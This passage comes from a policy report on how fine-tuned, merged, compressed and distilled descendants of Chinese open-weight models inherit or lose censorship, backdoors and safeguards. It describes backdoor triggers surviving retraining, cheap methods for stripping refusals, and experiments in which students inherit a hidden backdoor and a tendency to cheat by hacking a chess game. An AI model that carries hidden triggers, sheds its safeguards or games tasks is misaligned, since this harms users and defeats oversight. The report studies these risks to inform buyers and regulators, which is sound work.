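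People who want to exclude Chinese models can answer that a well-hidden backdoor would leave the same record. The developer controls all the training and could reserve the trigger for a crisis. China's intelligence law could oblige a company to help and to keep that help secret. On this view, a buyer who waits for proof will get it only after someone has used the backdoor.

The two sides differ mainly over how likely researchers would be to find a backdoor if there were one. Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If researchers would have found it 88% of the time, about the rate at which Microsoft's scanner found simple backdoors, their failure to find anything lowers the buyer's estimate to 1.3%. If they would have found it only 20% of the time, the estimate falls to 8.2%. These starting figures are invented, but they show why the same clean record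 can reassure one person much more than another.

The record is moderately reassuring about crude backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. For a backdoor that a well-resourced state designed to avoid detection, the lower figure is more realistic, and the record provides little evidence either way. A government that excludes a model for this reason is therefore acting on a judgement about the developer and the state behind it, and should not present the decision as a test result.

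Trusting the developer doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Casper and colleagues point out that open models are often handled by many people in several countries, any of whom could add one. A hospital that downloads a stranger's compressed copy of Llama has to trust the stranger as well as Meta.

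## Fine-tuned descendants: what further training keeps, removes and adds

The US vendor in case D trains a Chinese base model further and sells the result as a coding agent. In the foreword to its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee warned that renamed models carry "the original model's training and behavior". That is a sensible starting assumption, but further training can remove behaviour or add new behaviour.

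### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight by the same rule as the original training:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

Fine-tuning adjusts each of the model's weights in steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired answers. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if a given weight rose, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The loss is calculated only from the new examples. If a vendor trains on 100,000 repaired Python programs, the loss does not measure how the model answers questions about Taiwan, so no part of the training is aimed at correcting those answers.

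The answers can still change, because the same weights contribute to many kinds of output and an adjustment made for Python may affect others. A hidden trigger is more likely to survive fine-tuning. If no example contains the trigger, the model doesn't produce the triggered behaviour, so the software has nothing to correct.

The vendor can adjust all the weights or train a small added set. The best-known way to train an added set is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed. Where the model used a table of weights W, it now uses W + BA, and training changes only the two smaller tables, B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

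Multiplying B by A gives a table as large as W, so this small addition can change every entry in W. Its size is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. Testers can easily compare the tuned model with its base, because removing the added weights restores the base model exactly.

Fine-tuning can also be a very large job. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A vendor could call its model "fine-tuned" after an afternoon's work on a thousand examples or after months on a large computing cluster.

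### Merging and compression

A simple merge averages the weights of two models. Suppose two companies fine-tuned the same base. If w is a weight in the base, and a and b are the changes each company made to it, the average is:

½(w + a) + ½(w + b) = w + ½a + ½b

The merged model keeps the whole of the base but only half of each company's changes. If one company had trained away some of the base's censorship, half of that change might not be enough to keep the censorship from returning. If the other had added a backdoor, the merged model would keep only half of that change too. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so someone has to test the merged model to see whether the censorship has returned or the backdoor still works.

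The usual form of compression is quantisation, which rounds each weight to save memory. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.50 and 0.51, the base weight was 0.502, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.504. Both versions round to 0.50, so the change disappears. Rounding usually does little harm to a model's general ability, but it could erase some of the small adjustments from fine-tuning.

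Compressed copies are common because large models need so much memory. The Hugging Face page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, listed 25 models that others had made from it. Twelve were compressed copies, eleven were further fine-tunes, one was a merge and one was an added set of weights.

### What descendants keep

Casper and colleagues write that models get most of their core knowledge from initial training, and that developers have found it difficult to remove or substantially change that knowledge afterwards. A coding agent built on Kimi therefore probably retains most of Kimi's knowledge, even if the vendor's further training covered only software.

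Weak safeguards can also persist through fine-tuning. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. CAISI found weak protection against agentic hacking in GLM-5.2, and Fasano and colleagues found the same in GLM-5.3. Their tests differed, so the results can't show whether protection got better or worse. Z.ai also may not have tried very hard to improve it.

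The most relevant evidence on hidden triggers is Hu and colleagues' experiment with tool-using agents. They poisoned only the first stage of training, but the file-path trigger survived the clean training that followed. It worked far more often in the largest model than in the smallest. The smallest model may have forgotten more of the backdoor or never learned it as well, and the final scores are consistent with either explanation.

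Other results differ on how durable triggers are. The sleeper-agent backdoors could survive training meant to make the models safer, whereas extra training on clean text slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoors. None of these experiments shows how much clean training would erase a trigger from a model as large as R1. A vendor that knew the trigger could train the model to behave well when the trigger appears. But months of training on Python programs, done without knowing the trigger, are weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

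### Two attempts to remove DeepSeek's censorship

In 2025 two American companies retrained R1 to answer questions it had refused. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, called its version R1 1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, another DeepLearning.AI article, experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a program that recognised text on those topics in several languages, used it to find 40,000 prompts, and fine-tuned R1 on selected questions and answers.

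Microsoft made its version, MAI-DS-R1, available to developers on GitHub on 17 April 2025. GitHub (2025) announced that it gave access to "previously restricted information". According to *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft's documentation for the model on Hugging Face, the training set had about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics where people had reported bias, plus 110,000 examples about safety and refusals from Tulu 3, a public dataset.

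In its description for Azure customers, Microsoft says that R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets of prompts, so no other model was needed to supply the missing facts. R1 often had the information it refused to give. In an example from *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek model refused to explain what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, but described the protests when the researchers started its reasoning with "I know that". Retraining such a model mainly has to change whether it uses information it already has, which should be easier than teaching it new history.

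| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Perplexity | Microsoft |
| Company's test of censorship | Over 1,000 prompts in several languages | 3,300 prompts in 11 languages |
| Company's result | No sign of significant censorship | 99.3% of prompts answered |
| Effect on reasoning, according to the company | About the same as R1 | About the same as R1 |
| Independent check | Smaller version only | None known |

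Microsoft's documentation states that the model "blocked" 99.3% of the samples, but the surrounding text makes clear that this should read "unblocked". The remaining 0.7% is about 23 prompts. R1 1776 did equally well on this measure, though Microsoft scored its own model's answers as more relevant. Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a set of maths problems in Chinese. Perplexity had reported no loss in maths or reasoning, but it chose its own benchmarks, and Microsoft was testing a competitor's model.

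Both companies showed that their models answer more questions, which is only part of removing political slant. Microsoft counted how many prompts its model answered and scored whether the answers addressed the question. A fluent account of Beijing's position on Taiwan could score well on both. Perplexity came closer to measuring slant, because its human and automated graders also looked for overly sanitised answers. Neither company reported running a test like CrowdStrike's later coding test, so a Uyghur organisation can't assume that either model writes secure code for it.

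### The compressed copy that refused again

Rager and colleagues checked a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776, which Perplexity made from DeepSeek's distilled Llama model. A fixed list of questions can miss subjects nobody thought to include, so the researchers wrote a program that finds forbidden topics automatically. It starts the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and lets the model continue the list. The program then has the model write six ordinary requests about each topic and tries them out. If the model fails to cooperate at least half the time, the program counts the topic as refused and uses it to look for more.

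The researchers first tried the program on a version of Tulu 3, whose developers had published its safety training. It found about 30 of the 36 topics the model was supposed to refuse, so a clean result is encouraging but not conclusive.

At full precision, the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 refused none of the China-related topics tested. An 8-bit copy refused ten groups of them, including human rights, Taiwan and the Chinese political system. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the full-precision model gave an account of the protests, while the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologised that it couldn't answer.

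Perplexity's paying customers had the same problem. Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals through the company's API, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running the compressed version. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed version. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Compression could have caused this result by rounding away the small changes that fine-tuning had made, as in the arithmetic above. But Rager and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and 8-bit rounding is fairly mild, so not every compressed model should be expected to regain its parent's behavior. They also didn't test the full R1 1776, which has 671 billion weights, so the result doesn't apply directly to it. Still, the result is strong evidence that a buyer should test the exact file a vendor intends to run, because even an accurate certificate for the uncompressed model would have misled every user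 of the API.

The availability of hosting can also limit which retrained models a buyer can use. OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* page recorded in January 2026 that no provider had served MAI-DS-R1 through OpenRouter since 12 December 2025. A buyer who wanted Microsoft's version might have had to run all 671 billion weights itself, while the original R1 was easier to rent.

### What it costs to remove refusals

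Training can remove useful restrictions as well as political ones. In 2026, retraining reportedly cut a Z.ai model's refusal rate on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. The House Homeland Security Committee gives a similar cost for GLM-5.3, "a few thousand dollars in compute". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), by a technology blogger, puts it at about $1,200. Some estimates may include expenses that others leave out, such as failed attempts, but a small criminal group could afford any of them.

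Removing refusals takes far fewer resources than building a model because the knowledge is already in the model, as it was with the history that R1 censored. Some methods need no training and instead find and suppress the pattern inside the model that leads to a refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared several newer open models with their predecessors and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

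Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough training can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only make the safeguards harder to remove.

A bank whose chatbot runs on GLM-5.3 should care whether its own vendor removed the model's refusals. A stranger who removes them from a private copy doesn't change the bank's copy. A company that sells security-testing tools might remove refusals because its customers legitimately need to write exploits. The base model's published refusal scores would then be useless to anyone buying the product.

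### Losing safeguards by accident

A vendor can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which harmless fine-tuning made previously safe models produce harmful output. A likely reason is that nearly every example in an ordinary training set shows a request being fulfilled, so training on many such examples and no refusals reinforces compliance.

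*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately remove a model's refusals by training it on harmless examples alone. Even a careful reviewer may find nothing wrong with such data, so a vendor's assurance that it screened its training data for dangerous content doesn't establish that the finished model still refuses dangerous requests.

Microsoft's project suggests that vendors can train a model further without weakening its refusal of harmful requests. Teaching R1 to discuss subjects it had refused could easily have made it more compliant in general, but Microsoft included the 110,000 safety examples in the same training. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, the resulting model, MAI-DS-R1, produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. Microsoft ran this test itself, and the safety examples may not be the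 only cause of the result. A vendor that includes no examples of refusal should still expect some damage to the model's safety behavior.

The damage, like weak refusals in a base model, matters most in products that strangers can use. The vendor may put a filter around the model, which would block some harmful requests regardless of how fine-tuning had changed the weights.

### The vendor's own influence

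Fine-tuning lets another company shape the model. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek model nearly 100% successful at avoiding controversial topics*, which relays a Reuters report, describes how Huawei and researchers at Zhejiang University trained R1 to be more censored. They used 1,000 of Huawei's AI chips, and DeepSeek took no part. Huawei reported that the new model, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, avoided politically sensitive subjects almost every time and lost only about 1% of its performance. R1 1776 also descends from R1 but is less censored than R1, so knowing a model's ancestry is not enough to judge its censorship.

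R1 probably gained much of its own censorship in the same way. *R1dacted* tested DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. V3 censored 1,344 of them, or 13.4%. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it uses only prompts that R1 censored, but the result still fits the evidence above that DeepSeek's models became more restrictive through later training.

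Further training can also add skills that change how dangerous a model is. Vonk reports that Fasano and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 could take full control of a running program. GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. The second score is still low, but Z.ai produced the new ability by fine-tuning alone. A regulator who cleared GLM-5.2 because it couldn't build such attacks would have had no grounds for extending the clearance to GLM-5.3.

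An American vendor could also add a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues added one by fine-tuning on a modest number of poisoned examples, and an employee or a contractor who supplies training data could try the same. Casper and colleagues point out that when many parties modify a model in turn, it is harder to work out who is responsible for harm.

Carelessness is probably the more common danger. In the *Conditional misalignment* experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave harmful answers when its instructions mentioned coding, after being fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers chose that code for its flaws. A vendor that trains a coding agent on unfiltered customer code would have a lower proportion of flawed code, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would then be noticeable. It would be worth checking, since a coding agent's instructions nearly always mention coding.

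### What to ask the vendor in case D

A buyer first needs to know the name and exact version of the base model. Vendors don't always volunteer this. Customers of Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Anysphere, learned only after the launch that its base model was Chinese. Three further questions then help the buyer decide which published tests still apply.

The vendor should be able to say how many examples or tokens the further training used, and whether it changed all the weights or trained an added set. If the training was light and on a narrow subject, test results from the base model are a reasonable first guess about behaviour the new data didn't touch, but after heavy training they need to be checked again. Heavy training doesn't necessarily correct the base model's faults, since a million Python examples may contain nothing that would correct a political slant.

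The buyer needs to know which subjects and languages the vendor's fine-tuning data covered and who produced the examples. It should also ask whether the data included refusals and attempts to hijack the agent. If another model wrote some of the answers, that model is also part of the product's lineage, because the product can pick up its traits from those answers.

**Which inherited traits did the vendor retest?** A good answer names the trait and gives results on the same test for both the base model and the finished product, which is the version customers will use, after any merging and compression, with its normal instructions and tools. An answer like "We evaluated the model for safety" is too vague to be useful.

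Suppose a city government is considering an agent built on GLM-5.2. The vendor trained the model on 200,000 repaired programs, none of which contained a hidden instruction, and then compressed it to 8 bits. The vendor cites CAISI's tests, in which GLM-5.2 resisted every selected public hijacking attack, but CAISI tested the model before these changes, and the vendor's training rewarded the agent for following the instructions in its input. The city should request the same attacks on the compressed product, because a hijacked agent could damage its systems. It should also have the agent write code for those systems and check the code for flaws. The city can leave questions about Tiananmen Square until later unless it also plans to use the agent to write public information.

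If the vendor can't answer, the buyer can run these tests itself, but it must treat both the base model's weaknesses and the vendor's training as unknown. The buyer also needs new results whenever the vendor changes the base, the training or the compression. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the city's test results could be out of date within three months.

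## Distilled descendants: what passes through a teacher's outputs

In case E, someone trains Meta's Llama on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model contains none of R1's weights but may have picked up some of R1's behaviour.

### How distillation works

The maker collects prompts, say 100,000 maths and programming problems, and sends each one to R1. It keeps the answers that pass some check, such as having the right final number, and fine-tunes Llama on them. At each position in an answer, the loss is

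loss = −log p_S(R1's next token)

where p_S is the probability that the student, Llama, gives to the token R1 actually wrote. If that probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. If training raises it to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. Repeated over millions of tokens, this makes Llama more likely to write what R1 would have written.

Anyone who can run the teacher's weights has a richer method available. The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only the one token the teacher happened to pick. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

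KL = Σ p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

Here p_T is the teacher's probability for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same. R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can train a student this way. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text, or a few of the probabilities.

The student therefore inherits from two models. The base model supplies the starting weights, along with most of the knowledge and any backdoor already in them. The teacher supplies the text or probabilities that the student learns to imitate. *R1dacted* quotes one of DeepSeek's distilled models introducing itself as "DeepSeek-R1" in response to a sensitive question. It would not have learned that name from its base model, since DeepSeek started from models made by Alibaba and Meta.

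### Traits a reader could find in the text

A student model can pick up opinions, refusals, style and mistakes that appear in the answers it trains on. If R1 gives Beijing's position on Taiwan and the student's developer keeps that answer in the training data, the Llama student learns to give the same position. Someone who read the data could find the answer and delete it.

DeepSeek's own distilled models seem to have acquired censorship in this way. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* describes R1's censorship as passing to models distilled from it. The compressed R1 1776 that refused to discuss Tiananmen Square was built from one of these models, which was itself based on Llama, so its refusals most likely came from R1's answers. The distilled model that CrowdStrike tested may have learned to write insecure code in the same way.

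Other makers can choose different prompts. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports on a test by the AI company CTGT, which compared Chinese models with students distilled from them. CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, and had models from four American labs judge the answers. It found that distillation doesn't always pass on the teacher's censorship, but it tested only one pairing of models, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

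The result is plausible because if a bank distils R1 into Llama using only questions about company accounts, R1 has few occasions to refuse, and Llama's training data contains few refusals. A buyer in case E should therefore ask which prompts the maker used and what it removed from the answers.

### The owl experiments

Filtering can't remove a trait that leaves no readable sign in the data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that such traits can pass from teacher to student.

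Researchers gave a teacher model the instruction "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than a control student trained on numbers from the ordinary model.

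The team also passed on misaligned behaviour, and found the effect when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning, after filtering out references to the trait. Most of the main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through a fine-tuning service that no longer exists, so later researchers have had to work with open-weight models.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reused the original code. Each teacher produced 30,000 lists, of which they kept 10,000 after filtering, and they trained students with five different random seeds. They confirmed the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher told to admire Donald Trump, the Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for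 the control.

A simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. An auditor who inspected the numbers would probably have approved them.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step towards the trait, which changes its weights by Δ_T. The student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, which changes its weights by Δ_S. The theorem implies that

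Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the teacher's and student's changes to each weight and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. The teacher's step strengthened the trait, so the student's step strengthens it too. A total of zero means the student's step does not strengthen the trait.

The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises squared error, the case that Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through. Let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's step changes its outputs by about JΔ_T, which is the gap the student tries to close. Its training step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. So

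Δ_S · Δ_T = η × ‖JΔ_T‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

Suppose a preference for owls requires raising weight A by 0.02 and weight B by 0.01, and the teacher model's number lists depend only on A. A student trained to imitate those lists raises A but not B, so it acquires part of the preference even though the lists never mention owls.

The argument applies only when both models have the same J, and they do only if they start from the same weights. R1 and Llama differ in size and design, so their weights can't be paired up to calculate the sum. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which fits this account.

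The theorem covers only one small step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested a longer run with a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match three of the teacher's outputs that had no assigned meaning. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards digit recognition, the score fell to 10%. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though in a network far simpler than a language model.

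Sharing starting weights doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) taught an image classifier to confuse trousers with sandals, then had students with the same starting weights copy only its answers about digits. Students that were convolutional networks, a common design, picked up practically none of the confusion.

### Transfer between different models

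Later experiments have found exceptions to the shared-start rule. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia and OLMo research models, some of which differ only in their random initial weights or the order of their training data. They trained many students on number lists and counted a run as a success if the student's preference was stronger than every control's.

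| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column leaves out the unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than it shows. But the largest gain between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order was 61 points. A shared starting point makes transfer much stronger and more reliable, but transfer can occur without one.

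The gap between related and unrelated models narrowed when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer probably occurred because a teacher with this preference gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where the word does not appear. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

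Ordinary prose can also carry a teacher's traits past a filter. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a teacher with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. The preference passed to unrelated models even after a language model had removed answers that seemed to reveal it. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which human readers could often identify. The filter had therefore missed a visible trait, and visible traits can pass between any two models.

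Scrambling the data is not a reliable defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often each number came first, between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia. Paraphrasing also requires another model to rewrite the text, so the student learns from that model's outputs too.

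### How much depends on the training method

Some researchers think the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small added set of weights (LoRA) but not when they adjusted all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

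Feng and colleagues confirmed part of this. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student named cats 3% of the time when they adjusted all its weights and 87% when they used the smallest possible LoRA. But adjusting all the weights also transferred the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues got transfer this way in a small Pythia model. So "artifact" is too strong, especially as LoRA is a cheap and popular way to fine-tune. The results also suggest that a lighter adjustment isn't necessarily safer.

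The effect also varies by model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a smaller effect in Google's Gemma than in Qwen and almost none in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1, even with Llama as the teacher.

For case E, this evidence suggests that hidden transfer from R1 to Llama is a minor risk, because the two models don't share a starting point and hidden transfer to Llama has worked poorly. The risk is greater for a company that fine-tunes one Qwen model on the outputs of another. This could easily happen because so many Qwen derivatives are in circulation, and the company might not notice that the teacher and student are related. It might even choose a Qwen teacher because an American firm had retrained it.

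### Backdoors, skills and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could pass in the same way as a simple, harmless preference for owls. They trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, which it did about 95% of the time. They then trained copies of the original Qwen on about 90,000 of the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French.

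The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names (15.0% to 38.8% across students) and never on prompts with men's names or no names. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities, and the researchers had kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher. When students learned from plain text instead, the backdoor needed 4.5 million lists, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training.

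The same team steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by hacking the game. Students that learned from number lists the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A student can inherit a tendency to misbehave as an agent from data unrelated to agents.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether a skill, rather than a backdoor, transfers between model families. Training a Qwen model on answers to unrelated questions from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. Nvidia's Nemotron, trained on answers from the same kind of Qwen teacher, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

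If R1 had a backdoor, it would be unlikely to reach the Llama student through ordinary maths answers. The student's maker wouldn't know the trigger, so the answers would probably contain no example of the triggered behaviour, and subliminal transfer is weak between unrelated models. This is an inference from small experiments, and most of this research uses a teacher and student from the same base model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) acknowledges that pairs of different models would be closer to practical distillation. A backdoor in Llama itself is a more direct concern.

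### American teachers of Chinese models

Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory (AA26-251A) that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The three US security agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

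The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object that the companies took proprietary capabilities on an industrial scale and broke the American developers' terms of use. They describe a grey market of intermediaries, called "transfer stations", that forward requests and hide their origin. When an American company blocks one route, software switches the requests to another.

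In the advisory, the agencies allege that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They also allege that MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model, that StepFun used Claude and GPT models for Step 4, and that Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer-service skills.

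American developers had made similar accusations in February. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it can see its own traffic, so its figures deserve some weight.

DeepSeek had already denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, during the peer review of its 2025 *Nature* article on R1. It acknowledged, however, that the web pages used to train the underlying base model could have contained AI-generated text. A model can therefore be trained on another model's outputs without its developer intending it.

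The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek also don't fit. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, whereas the original R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong end date, but the list can't be accurate for the original R1.

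It's also hard to tell how much the American outputs contributed. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.03% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. But a small amount of well-chosen text late in training can change a model greatly, so the agencies could still be right that distillation is central to these companies' work.

A Chinese model distilled from American models doesn't automatically get their safeguards. A White House memo, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. But a company wouldn't need to strip anything, because a student model can't copy the filters around Claude from its answers, and successful programming answers contain no refusals to imitate.

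The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful. If a company did this well, the student model might learn errors that its developer hadn't noticed, and those errors could also affect an office using the model.

### Why one country's name is not enough

The model in case E has an American base model, Llama, and a Chinese teacher model, R1. If the agencies are right about DeepSeek, R1 itself had American teacher models. The person who trained Llama on R1's answers could live in a third country, such as Brazil.

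A rule based only on starting weights would classify this model as American, even if it repeats R1's refusals about Tiananmen Square. Counting teachers as well would make it partly Chinese, but would make Kimi K3 partly American for the same reason. Few officials who want to exclude Chinese models would accept Kimi on that basis.

A more useful description would name the base model and each teacher separately, and say what kind of text each teacher supplied. The entry for case E might be "Llama 70B, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths problems". A buyer would then know to check Llama for hidden triggers and R1's answers for slant and mistakes. But developers have less reason to disclose a teacher than a base model, especially if using the teacher broke another company's terms.

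## Finding out which model a product contains

The House committees' November 2026 report examined Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash, three American companies that use Chinese models. US law doesn't prohibit this, as Tolomia noted in *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use* (2026). But customers often can't tell when a product uses one.

Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without naming the model it was based on. A developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request. One request contained the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", which pointed to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of inspection, and Cursor soon blocked it again. Fynn's method worked only because of an oversight, and the identifier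 didn't prove which model Cursor had used until the company confirmed it.

eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Anysphere's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from March, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Anysphere chose it after comparing models on their coding knowledge, their ability to track a program's state and how well they predicted Anysphere's own code. It then trained Kimi on a large dataset, mostly code, and rewarded it for solving programming tasks.

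A Cursor executive said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. For Composer 2.5, released in May, figures in *Model Drop* (2026) imply 15%. Both versions started from the same Kimi weights, and the percentage fell only because Anysphere did more training of its own, so it is a poor measure of what the product inherited. The committees wrote that Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. The company has set no timetable, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

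Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The company declined to comment on the House report. According to IANS, the House committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

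DoorDash told investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but the company could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

Because of the $5,000 threshold, 25 is a minimum. The threshold is also based on cost rather than the sensitivity of the data. A small model that sorts customer complaints might cost a few hundred dollars and still process thousands of names and addresses.

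### Declarations and repository tags

The simplest way to find out what a product contains is to ask the supplier. A written declaration gives the buyer something to enforce in court, but it proves only what the supplier claimed. The wording of the question also matters. If a buyer had asked who developed Composer 2, Anysphere could truthfully have said that it did, since it did most of the training. The question "Which existing weights did you start from?" would have been harder to answer misleadingly.

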